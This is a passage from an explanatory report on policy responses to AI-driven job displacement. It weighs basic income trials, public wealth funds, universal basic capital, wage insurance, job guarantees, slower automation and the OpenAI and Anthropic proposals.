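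Bohmann and colleagues think individual control over the money explains the contrast. Their recipients lived alone when the trial began, whereas the American payments went to households averaging three people, or about $333 a month per person. A case from the San Francisco Bay Area fits this explanation. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilot programs, partly funded by Google, that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Within three months, one recipient with a small son was also supporting her mother and sister, who had moved in.

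Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net may also have helped, because German recipients are less likely to have to spend the money on medical bills. The German trial also had only a tenth as many recipients, and they were less poor. The lasting gains are encouraging, but another trial needs to reproduce them before anyone relies on them.

The payments in the American trial did not fix health problems. Recipients used more medical care, and more of them reported disabilities that limited their work, perhaps because they saw doctors more often. OpenResearch concluded that cash alone cannot solve chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

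American recipients spent almost all of the money each month, mostly on everyday goods and services. German recipients saved about a third of theirs and gave 7–8% to family, friends and charities. They also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and slept longer.

### Monthly payments or a lump sum

The Kenyan trial compared three ways of paying adults the same amount, roughly $500 each by the time of the main survey in late 2019 and early 2020. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, people in 44 villages expected payments for 12 years, people in 80 villages expected them for two years, and people in another 71 received a lump sum.

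Where people expected 12 years of payments, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their income after costs nearly doubled. Total working hours did not change, but people moved from farm wage labor to self-employment. Depression fell. The lump sum had similar or larger effects on businesses, and the two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the cost of starting a business. Suppose a market stall costs $300. Someone who saves a quarter of a $22.50 monthly payment needs more than four years to buy it, but someone with a lump sum can buy it at once. People who expect ten more years of payments can afford to save or borrow for the stall. Those whose payments are about to stop have less time to save and no further payments to rely on if the business fails.

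This makes a lump sum attractive for a poor country that wants to help people earn more. It is less suitable for mass unemployment, because people who cannot earn a living need an income that does not run out. The lump sum also improved mental health less than the 12-year payments.

### What the trials cannot show

Most trials are too small to affect wages or prices. When 107 people in a country of more than 80 million receive money, employers don't change what they pay. Kasy and Lehner expect a UBI to strengthen workers by making it easier to refuse bad jobs, while some critics fear that employers would cut pay because workers had another income. In the model in Bernhard and colleagues' paper, either could happen. Wages rose in the Kenyan villages where everyone received payments. But this evidence is of little use for predicting what would happen in a highly automated economy, because a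 worker who can refuse low pay gains little if a machine can do the job for less.

Trials are also temporary, and few people would abandon a career for three years of $1,000 a month, which adds up to $36,000. Forty years of payments would add up to $480,000. The American trial's effect on work grew over its three years, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. Alaska's dividend is permanent, but at about $100 a month it is too small to show how a larger permanent payment would affect work.

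Outside funders paid for every trial. About 140,000 private donors funded the German one, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Recipients therefore got the money without paying the taxes that a national UBI would require. The trials measure how people respond to having more income, but not to also keeping less of each extra dollar they earn. The combined effect on work would probably be larger than the effect measured in the trials.

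The participants could also find jobs if they wanted them. This matters most for automation, and it makes the results on work both less informative and less important. A reduction in work costs the economy roughly:

fall in output ≈ labor share × fall in hours worked

If people work 5% less, output falls by about 3% when the labor share is 60%, but by 0.15% when the labor share is 3%, as in the imaginary country after automation. A government that pays a UBI because machines do most of the work has little reason to worry that people will work less.

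The trials hardly address what would then be the more important question of how people live on a payment when they have no prospect of a job. The German trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that recipients benefited partly because they kept their jobs, which provided social contact, status and daily structure. The well-being gains may therefore not carry over to people whom machines have replaced.

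National programs could eventually provide more evidence. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country, now pays unconditional transfers to its citizens, according to El Ciudadano's *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality* (2026). The results will include effects on local prices and politics, but a small island economy is a poor guide to a large industrial one.

### Basic income as an answer to AI

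Technology executives are among the best-known supporters of UBI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long argued that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers, and he helped start the American trial for that reason. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million paid to participants, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

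*AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarizes several proposals. Sam Altman wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates. Elon Musk calls for a government-funded "Universal High Income", which would presumably provide a comfortable living and not just the basics. The futurist Martin Ford argues that if jobs no longer give consumers money to spend, something else must. His argument applies better to a sudden slump than to the long run.

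Altman's and Musk's companies would profit from the automation that makes the payments necessary, and a promise of future income makes job losses easier to accept. These are reasons to ask how large the payments would be, what tax would fund them and when they would start, but not evidence that the policy would fail.

Other proposals would pay only the people whom AI has harmed. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, Mureithi (2026) describes an "automation dividend" that would use a tax on part of the productivity gains from AI to fund an income floor for displaced workers. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan calculates the cost of an insurance program for people whose jobs AI disrupts.

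Paying only workers who lose their jobs to AI is far cheaper than a UBI while there are few of them. Mureithi cites 87,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI between January and May 2026. Paying each of those workers $12,000 would cost about $1 billion, or one three-thousandth of the cost of a UBI. But officials would have to decide who lost a job because of AI, and employers' explanations are unreliable. The payments would also miss graduates whom nobody hired, a group that seems to have borne much of the harm so far. These problems would matter less if most people lost their jobs, because a targeted program would then pay almost everyone.

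### Prices and rents

A UBI paid for by taxes would mostly move spending from some people to others, so it would cause less inflation than critics often suggest. If $1.6 trillion moved in this way, and recipients spent 90 cents of each dollar where taxpayers would have spent 60, total spending would rise by $480 billion, or 1.5% of US GDP. A central bank could offset that by raising interest rates. If the government created new money instead, the whole $3.24 trillion would be extra income, and inflation would be a much more serious danger.

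The Kenyan payments equaled about 15% of village spending, and Banerjee and colleagues could not detect a change in consumer prices. But the estimates were imprecise, and villages can buy goods from elsewhere more easily than a whole country can. An automated economy would be better able to keep prices down, since it could make more of most goods cheaply when demand rose.

Housing is different because a city cannot quickly add land. If 1,000 tenants compete for 1,000 apartments and each has $300 more a month, landlords can raise rents by up to $300 without anyone living in a better home. In the Kenyan trial, the value of people's land rose by more than the cash they had received. They had improved some of the land, but part of the rise probably reflected higher prices, perhaps because the villages had become better places to live.

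Tenants might not lose the whole payment to higher rents, though. A national UBI takes money from richer residents through taxes, so the total income of an expensive city might not rise. People could also move to cheaper towns and keep the payment, and American recipients were more likely than others to move to a different area. But if land becomes scarcer relative to everything else, as it might in a fully automated economy, a payment that rises only with average prices would cover less and less of the rent. Tying the payment to national income would help, as would a tax on land.

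### Whether the payment would be enough

A payment of $12,000 is below the US poverty line for a single person, which is about $16,000, and would replace less than a quarter of a $50,000 salary. Paying every adult $50,000 would cost $13.5 trillion, or 42% of current GDP. The economy would have to be 4.2 times as large for this to cost a tenth of GDP. That would take about sixty years at 2.4% annual growth, or ten years at the 15.4% in the extreme scenario for 2030. A UBI can therefore replace lost wages only if automation makes the country much richer. Otherwise, the payments will leave most displaced workers far poorer than before.

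A UBI also pays everyone the same amount, though some people need more. Someone who needs ten hours of paid care a week at $20 an hour spends $10,400 a year on it, which would leave $1,600 of a $12,000 UBI for everything else. If the government ended Social Security to pay for a UBI, a typical retired worker would get $12,000 a year instead of a pension of about $24,000.

The trials are a poor guide to this problem. The American trial excluded households with anyone receiving federal disability benefits or living in public housing, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment programs. New legislation also protected participants from losing other benefits when the payments raised their income. The Finnish trial kept housing benefits and extra payments for children. Paying a UBI on top of such programs would address the problem, but it would save little administration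 and cost close to its full price.

### Who controls the payment

*UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, makes the common criticism that unearned income holds people back. The trials partly support this, in that American recipients worked less and did not find better jobs, but the effects were modest. The criticism also depends on people having opportunities to miss, and they may have few if automation eliminates most jobs.

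A basic income could also make people politically dependent. Kulveit and colleagues warned that a state has leverage over citizens who live on its payments. Supporters expect a universal payment to be safer from cuts than welfare for the poor, because cutting it would hurt almost every voter.

Alaska shows that this protection is limited. In October 2026 nearly 600,000 residents were each due a dividend of $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, an amount set by the legislature (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, calculates that the formula in state law would have paid about $3,900. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, puts the total difference at $1.8 billion, which makes it the largest source of revenue for the state budget.

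Cutting an equal payment hurts the poor most. An Alaskan family of four lost about $10,800, which is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income but about 2% of a $500,000 one. Alaskans with jobs could absorb the loss, but people who relied entirely on the payment would have no wages to live on while they waited for the next election.

Alaska's dividend has lasted for more than four decades. Residents own the fund collectively through the state, so they cannot sell or withdraw a share of it, and legislators decide each year how much to pay out.

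## Sharing ownership or preserving work instead

People who live on a yearly payment depend on whoever sets it, as Alaskans found when their legislature cut the dividend. Governments could make people less dependent by giving them a share in owning the machines and the income from them, or by keeping people in paid work.

### How large a public wealth fund would have to be

A public wealth fund is a state-owned portfolio of shares and other assets whose returns the government can pay out to citizens. A simple formula gives the size it needs:

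fund per person = yearly payment ÷ payout rate

At a payout rate of 4%, paying someone $12,000 a year requires $300,000 in assets. Covering all 270 million American adults would require $81 trillion, which is about two and a half times US GDP and 40% more than the value of all the shares American households own.

Sharing ownership of the AI companies alone would provide far too little income to replace lost wages. Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion at its offer price, or roughly $4,100 per American adult. A fund that owned the entire company would pay each adult $163 a year.

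If the government deposited 2% of today's GDP ($640 billion) in the fund every year and earned 5%, the fund would take 41 years to reach $81 trillion. Automation could shorten the wait by raising returns. At a 20% return, the fund could pay out 16% a year, so it would need only $75,000 per person and could reach that in 11 years. People who lost their jobs in the meantime would still need another source of income.

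Norway's oil fund, which received its first deposit in 1996, is already worth more than $300,000 per person, though Norway spends the returns on public services instead of paying dividends. A country without a resource like oil could build a fund through taxes or by requiring companies to issue new shares to it. If every company issued shares equal to 1% of its existing ones each year, the fund would own 26% of each company after 30 years. This would cost the owners about as much as a 20% tax on a 5% return, so it could discourage investment just as such a tax could.

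In 1976 the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that profitable companies issue shares worth 20% of their profits to funds run by the unions. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a center-right government abolished the funds less than ten years later.

### Shares for each person

Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) compares proposals by how much control citizens would get over the machines. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund also has a shareholder's rights, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" gives people their own shares, so they receive dividends without going through the state. In the most extreme version, each citizen controls actual equipment and can shut it down with a kill switch, much as workers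 withhold their labor in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly.

The government could instead pay cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might not be enough. People might save too little or invest badly, a few people could own most of the machines and gain power over everyone else, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. They also think critics may exaggerate how fragile a basic income would be, because every developed country already supports many people who do little paid work.

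When people are free to sell their shares, ownership can end up in a few hands, as it did in Russia. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and a small group soon controlled the largest companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people could not then use their capital in an emergency. Shares also give little control when founders keep most of the votes.

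The United States already has a small program of this kind. A law passed in July 2025 puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5% return, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, enough to pay $96 a year. Reaching $300,000 by that age would take a deposit of about $125,000 at birth. Doing this for the 3.6 million babies born each year would cost $450 billion, or 1.4% of GDP. That is much less than a basic income would cost, but it would not help someone who is 45 now and loses a job.

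Anthropic (2026) wants to extend these accounts first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or relocate, and shares in AI companies could partly fund the accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow too slowly to protect people who lose their jobs soon.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone some AI computing capacity to use, sell or donate. Its value as income would depend on how the grant was defined. A right to a fixed amount of AI work that sells for $12,000 a year would sell for about $920 if the price fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's estimate implies. A fixed fraction of all compute would hold its value better, because the amount of work it could do would grow as the price fell. Most people without a business would probably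 sell their share, so the program would become a basic income paid for by whoever supplied the chips.

### The windfall clause

A company could also promise to share its profits before it has any. *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, by elsiejang1, describes a windfall clause, which commits AI companies to donate a large share of their profits above a set threshold. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in a 2020 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The promise costs little when extreme profits seem unlikely, so a company might make it in return for goodwill.

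Suppose the clause takes 1% of a company's annual profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profit between 1% and 10%. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. The $55 billion a year that investors seemed to expect from Anthropic would trigger no payment. A company that made $6 trillion in profit would owe about $970 billion, or $121 for each person on Earth.

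The clause raises no money if competition passes the gains on to customers or spreads them across many companies, even if most people have lost their jobs. It also has to remain binding on a company that has become extremely powerful, and OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that it would. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit, but dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025.

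### What work provides besides pay

Replacing a person's income may not replace everything they lose with their job. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that jobs also give people a daily structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on people who do not work. In one Australian study of unemployed people, money trouble was the strongest predictor of low well-being, but status, daily structure and purpose also mattered.

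Losing a job can damage health for decades. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, displaced workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher 20 years later. Some studies find that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than employed people but feel about equally good from day to day, possibly because they have more time for things they enjoy.

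In a 2022 study of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues offered some people a job and others the same amount of money. The job improved psychological well-being much more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. This is strong evidence that work can be valuable in itself, but refugees in a camp have few other ways to spend their time.

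Evidence from richer countries supports the same conclusion. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working, even in a US study where the average prize was $7.2 million in today's money. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or worked shorter hours. However, the winners could choose whether to leave their jobs, and most of their friends presumably still worked.

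Retirees are the main counterexample to the claim that well-being depends on having work. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people through retirement, about 70% had little change in well-being. But 20–30% of retirees feel that they were forced to stop working, and their well-being declines much as it does for people who lose their jobs. Retirement also seems to speed up cognitive decline.

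Social expectations explain part of the difference in happiness between retirees and the unemployed. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. If most people were out of work, joblessness might carry less shame, but layoffs in only some occupations would leave the stigma in place. Other activities can also provide some of what a job does. Older people, for example, benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week.

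Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but insufficient. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company profits from automation, but their conclusion is well supported. This does not mean that governments should preserve jobs, because some people may thrive with enough money and activities they choose freely.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining helps displaced workers move into occupations that are still hiring. Evidence on traditional government programs is mixed, according to Anthropic, but short courses designed with particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. The most successful programs screen applicants and mainly help low-paid workers move into better-paid fields. Their results may not apply to a 50-year-old accountant, who will probably earn less in any new occupation. Retraining stops working if AI can do the new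 job before the student finishes training, or if thousands of graduates compete for a few openings.

Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. If someone who earned $60,000 takes a job at $40,000 and the insurance covers half the difference, the worker has $50,000 for as long as the payments last. This gives the worker a reason to take the job instead of waiting for a better one.

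The best evidence on wage insurance comes from an American program for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that the insurance shortened unemployment by almost four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. The government recovered the cost by paying less in unemployment benefits and collecting more in taxes. Trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Tawil recommends piloting wage insurance and practical training now, since both would be useful under several forecasts of how AI will affect jobs.

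Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who cannot find a job. It would also become expensive if wages fell for most people, because nearly everyone would be entitled to it. Anthropic warns more generally that some measures designed for a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment.

### Subsidized and guaranteed jobs

A wage subsidy makes people cheaper to employ. If a worker costs $25 an hour and a machine does the same work for $15, a subsidy of just over $10 keeps the worker in the job. If the machine's cost then falls 13-fold to $1.15, the government has to pay 95% of the wage for work that is now worth very little.

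Anthropic proposes a related measure, multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI but move staff into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. Research on subsidies for keeping workers during recessions finds that they preserve jobs but can also prop up unproductive companies. Such subsidies do little for people who have not yet been hired.

Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it. In 2020 an Austrian program began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, a town near Vienna. The town includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner found that participants' incomes rose and that they had more daily structure and social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. The trial covered only about a hundred people, but it directly tested whether a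 guaranteed job could restore the benefits of work that Jahoda described.

Larger programs have also had good results. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men in conservation work during the Great Depression. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, but the study found no short-run effect on their wages or employment.

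Government jobs for citizens were widespread in the Gulf states until oil prices crashed in 2014. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees, but government jobs also paid better and demanded less, so the comparison may not show how ordinary guaranteed work would affect well-being. Many young people in the region stayed unemployed while they waited for a government job.

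Suppose a guaranteed job costs $45,000 a year, including supervision and materials. Employing the roughly 14 million additional unemployed people in the extreme scenario for 2030 would cost about $630 billion a year, or 2% of today's GDP. Employing half the labor force would cost $3.8 trillion, more than paying every adult $12,000 a year. A job guarantee can therefore employ people after a limited wave of layoffs, but under full automation it becomes a basic income that requires people to show up for work, unless others value the work because a human does it. Anthropic suggests expanding public spending on teaching, care and other community work, where the United States already has shortages.

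### Shorter hours, reserved jobs and slower automation

Shorter hours divide the remaining work among more people. If 100 people work 40 hours a week and AI reduces the work by a fifth, a 32-hour week keeps all of them employed. To keep their weekly pay the same, the employer has to raise hourly pay by 25%. The company can afford this if each worker produces 25% more an hour, but the owners then give up the whole gain from the technology. If the state forces shorter hours at the same weekly pay on companies that have not become more productive, the higher labor costs give them another reason to automate.

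The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz studied France's cut in the standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. Workers whose hours fell were more likely to lose their jobs than similar workers who already had shorter weeks. Voluntary schemes have done better. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 companies chose to continue the four-day week after the trial, though they had probably volunteered because they expected to manage a shorter week.

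In the imaginary country, automation leaves work for only 60 of 600 workers. Sharing that work equally would give each of the 600 a four-hour week and $5,000 a year. Shorter hours therefore keep giving people status and routine long after they stop providing a living wage.

Governments can also reserve jobs for people by law. This can keep people employed even if machines are better and cheaper, but customers pay for it, and the cost grows as machines improve. Anthropic cites research showing that occupational licenses, which reserve work for qualified people, reduce employment and raise prices without making society better off. Companies may also move work abroad if customers can buy the service online.

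Slower automation would give people time to adjust. One way to slow it is to let companies cut jobs only as quickly as people leave. Cognitive workers normally quit at a rate of 0.63% a month, so it would take about 38 months to eliminate the 21.5% of cognitive jobs that disappear in the extreme scenario. But people quit less when jobs are scarce, and at half the normal rate it would take more than six years. The rule would also put the burden on young people, because companies would stop hiring. If machines eventually did everything, slowing automation would only delay the need for another source of income.

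A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, so Anthropic would support government rules on the pace of displacement only if they applied to every company. It would want the rules introduced once disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, at about 10% unemployment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026 (summarized in The Next Web, 2026, and The Decoder). Anthropic published its framework in June.

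| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A national wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, that pays citizens directly | Capital accounts now, with a wealth fund as one option if unemployment reaches record levels |
| Work | Retraining and trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay | Retraining, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, and slower displacement in a severe downturn |
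| Taxes | Higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly on automated labor | Lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as options but does not endorse any |
| Access to AI | Treat it as being as basic as literacy or electricity | Training for business customers |

OpenAI is more specific about taxes on owners. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told policymakers they could rely more on "capital-based revenues". Anthropic ties its proposals to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks, but says it is not ready to recommend particular policies for the highest level.

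That trigger could come late. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's own research institute, unemployment is 11.9% in 2030, below the American peak of 14.8% in April 2020, so the plans for permanent income replacement would not yet apply. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labor force participation and the labor share.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Anthropic published its framework. Both have an interest in avoiding harsher regulation. If governments treat AI as a basic service, they may end up paying for OpenAI's products. If every citizen owns AI shares, voters have a reason to oppose rules that reduce AI companies' profits. A public wealth fund has the same drawback, since the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. These conflicts of interest do not make the proposals bad. Taxes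 on AI profits would cost the companies money, and shared ownership would help the public even if it also helped the companies politically.

### How researchers, economists and the public compare the options

In July 2026, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, evaluated eleven policies against four criteria:

- how much control they give people over their lives and their government
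- how well they protect living standards
- how easily governments could introduce them
- how well they hold up across different futures

These criteria conflict. Retraining, for example, is easy to introduce but depends on jobs being available. Universal capital would work after full automation but takes decades to build. Any ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, used multiple automated agents to assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without work. It recommends a phased approach built on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. The case for the negative income tax is strong because payments would rise automatically as people lost their earnings, without a forecast, an unemployment trigger or a new law. But it would still rely on the government's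 ability to tax the machines' owners, and it would not give recipients any control over the machines.

The DeepMind Institute states that its essays are not Google's official view. Jacobs and Imas are both employees of Google DeepMind.

Economists prefer narrower measures than the public does. In the Chicago Fed working paper, Karger and colleagues found that 71.8% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The general public supported both the targeted and the broad programs.

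The economists' preference for retraining fits their forecasts. They expect most adults to stay in the labor force even if AI progress is rapid, and retraining could still help many people then. Their preference is less useful as advice for an economy where machines do nearly everything. Given retraining's mixed record, it is also somewhat surprising that it is so much more popular than the other two. The public may value having a job more, or may trust the labor market less.

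### What had become law by December 2026

Several narrow measures on AI and jobs were law by December 2026. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Another Illinois law requires community college courses to have a human instructor. Both laws reserve work for people, although the therapy law mainly aims to protect patients. A California law in force since January 2025 limits contract terms that let a studio replace a performer's work with a digital copy. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

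In March 2025, New York began asking employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. The answers could help show how many jobs AI eliminates, but they depend on employers' own explanations.

These measures regulate particular jobs or collect information, and none replaces lost wages. The federal accounts for newborns spread ownership, but Congress did not create them in response to AI, and the first children to receive them will turn 18 in 2043. Brookings reports that some elected officials and candidates support larger measures, such as public wealth funds, taxes on companies' AI use and more generous unemployment insurance for white-collar workers.
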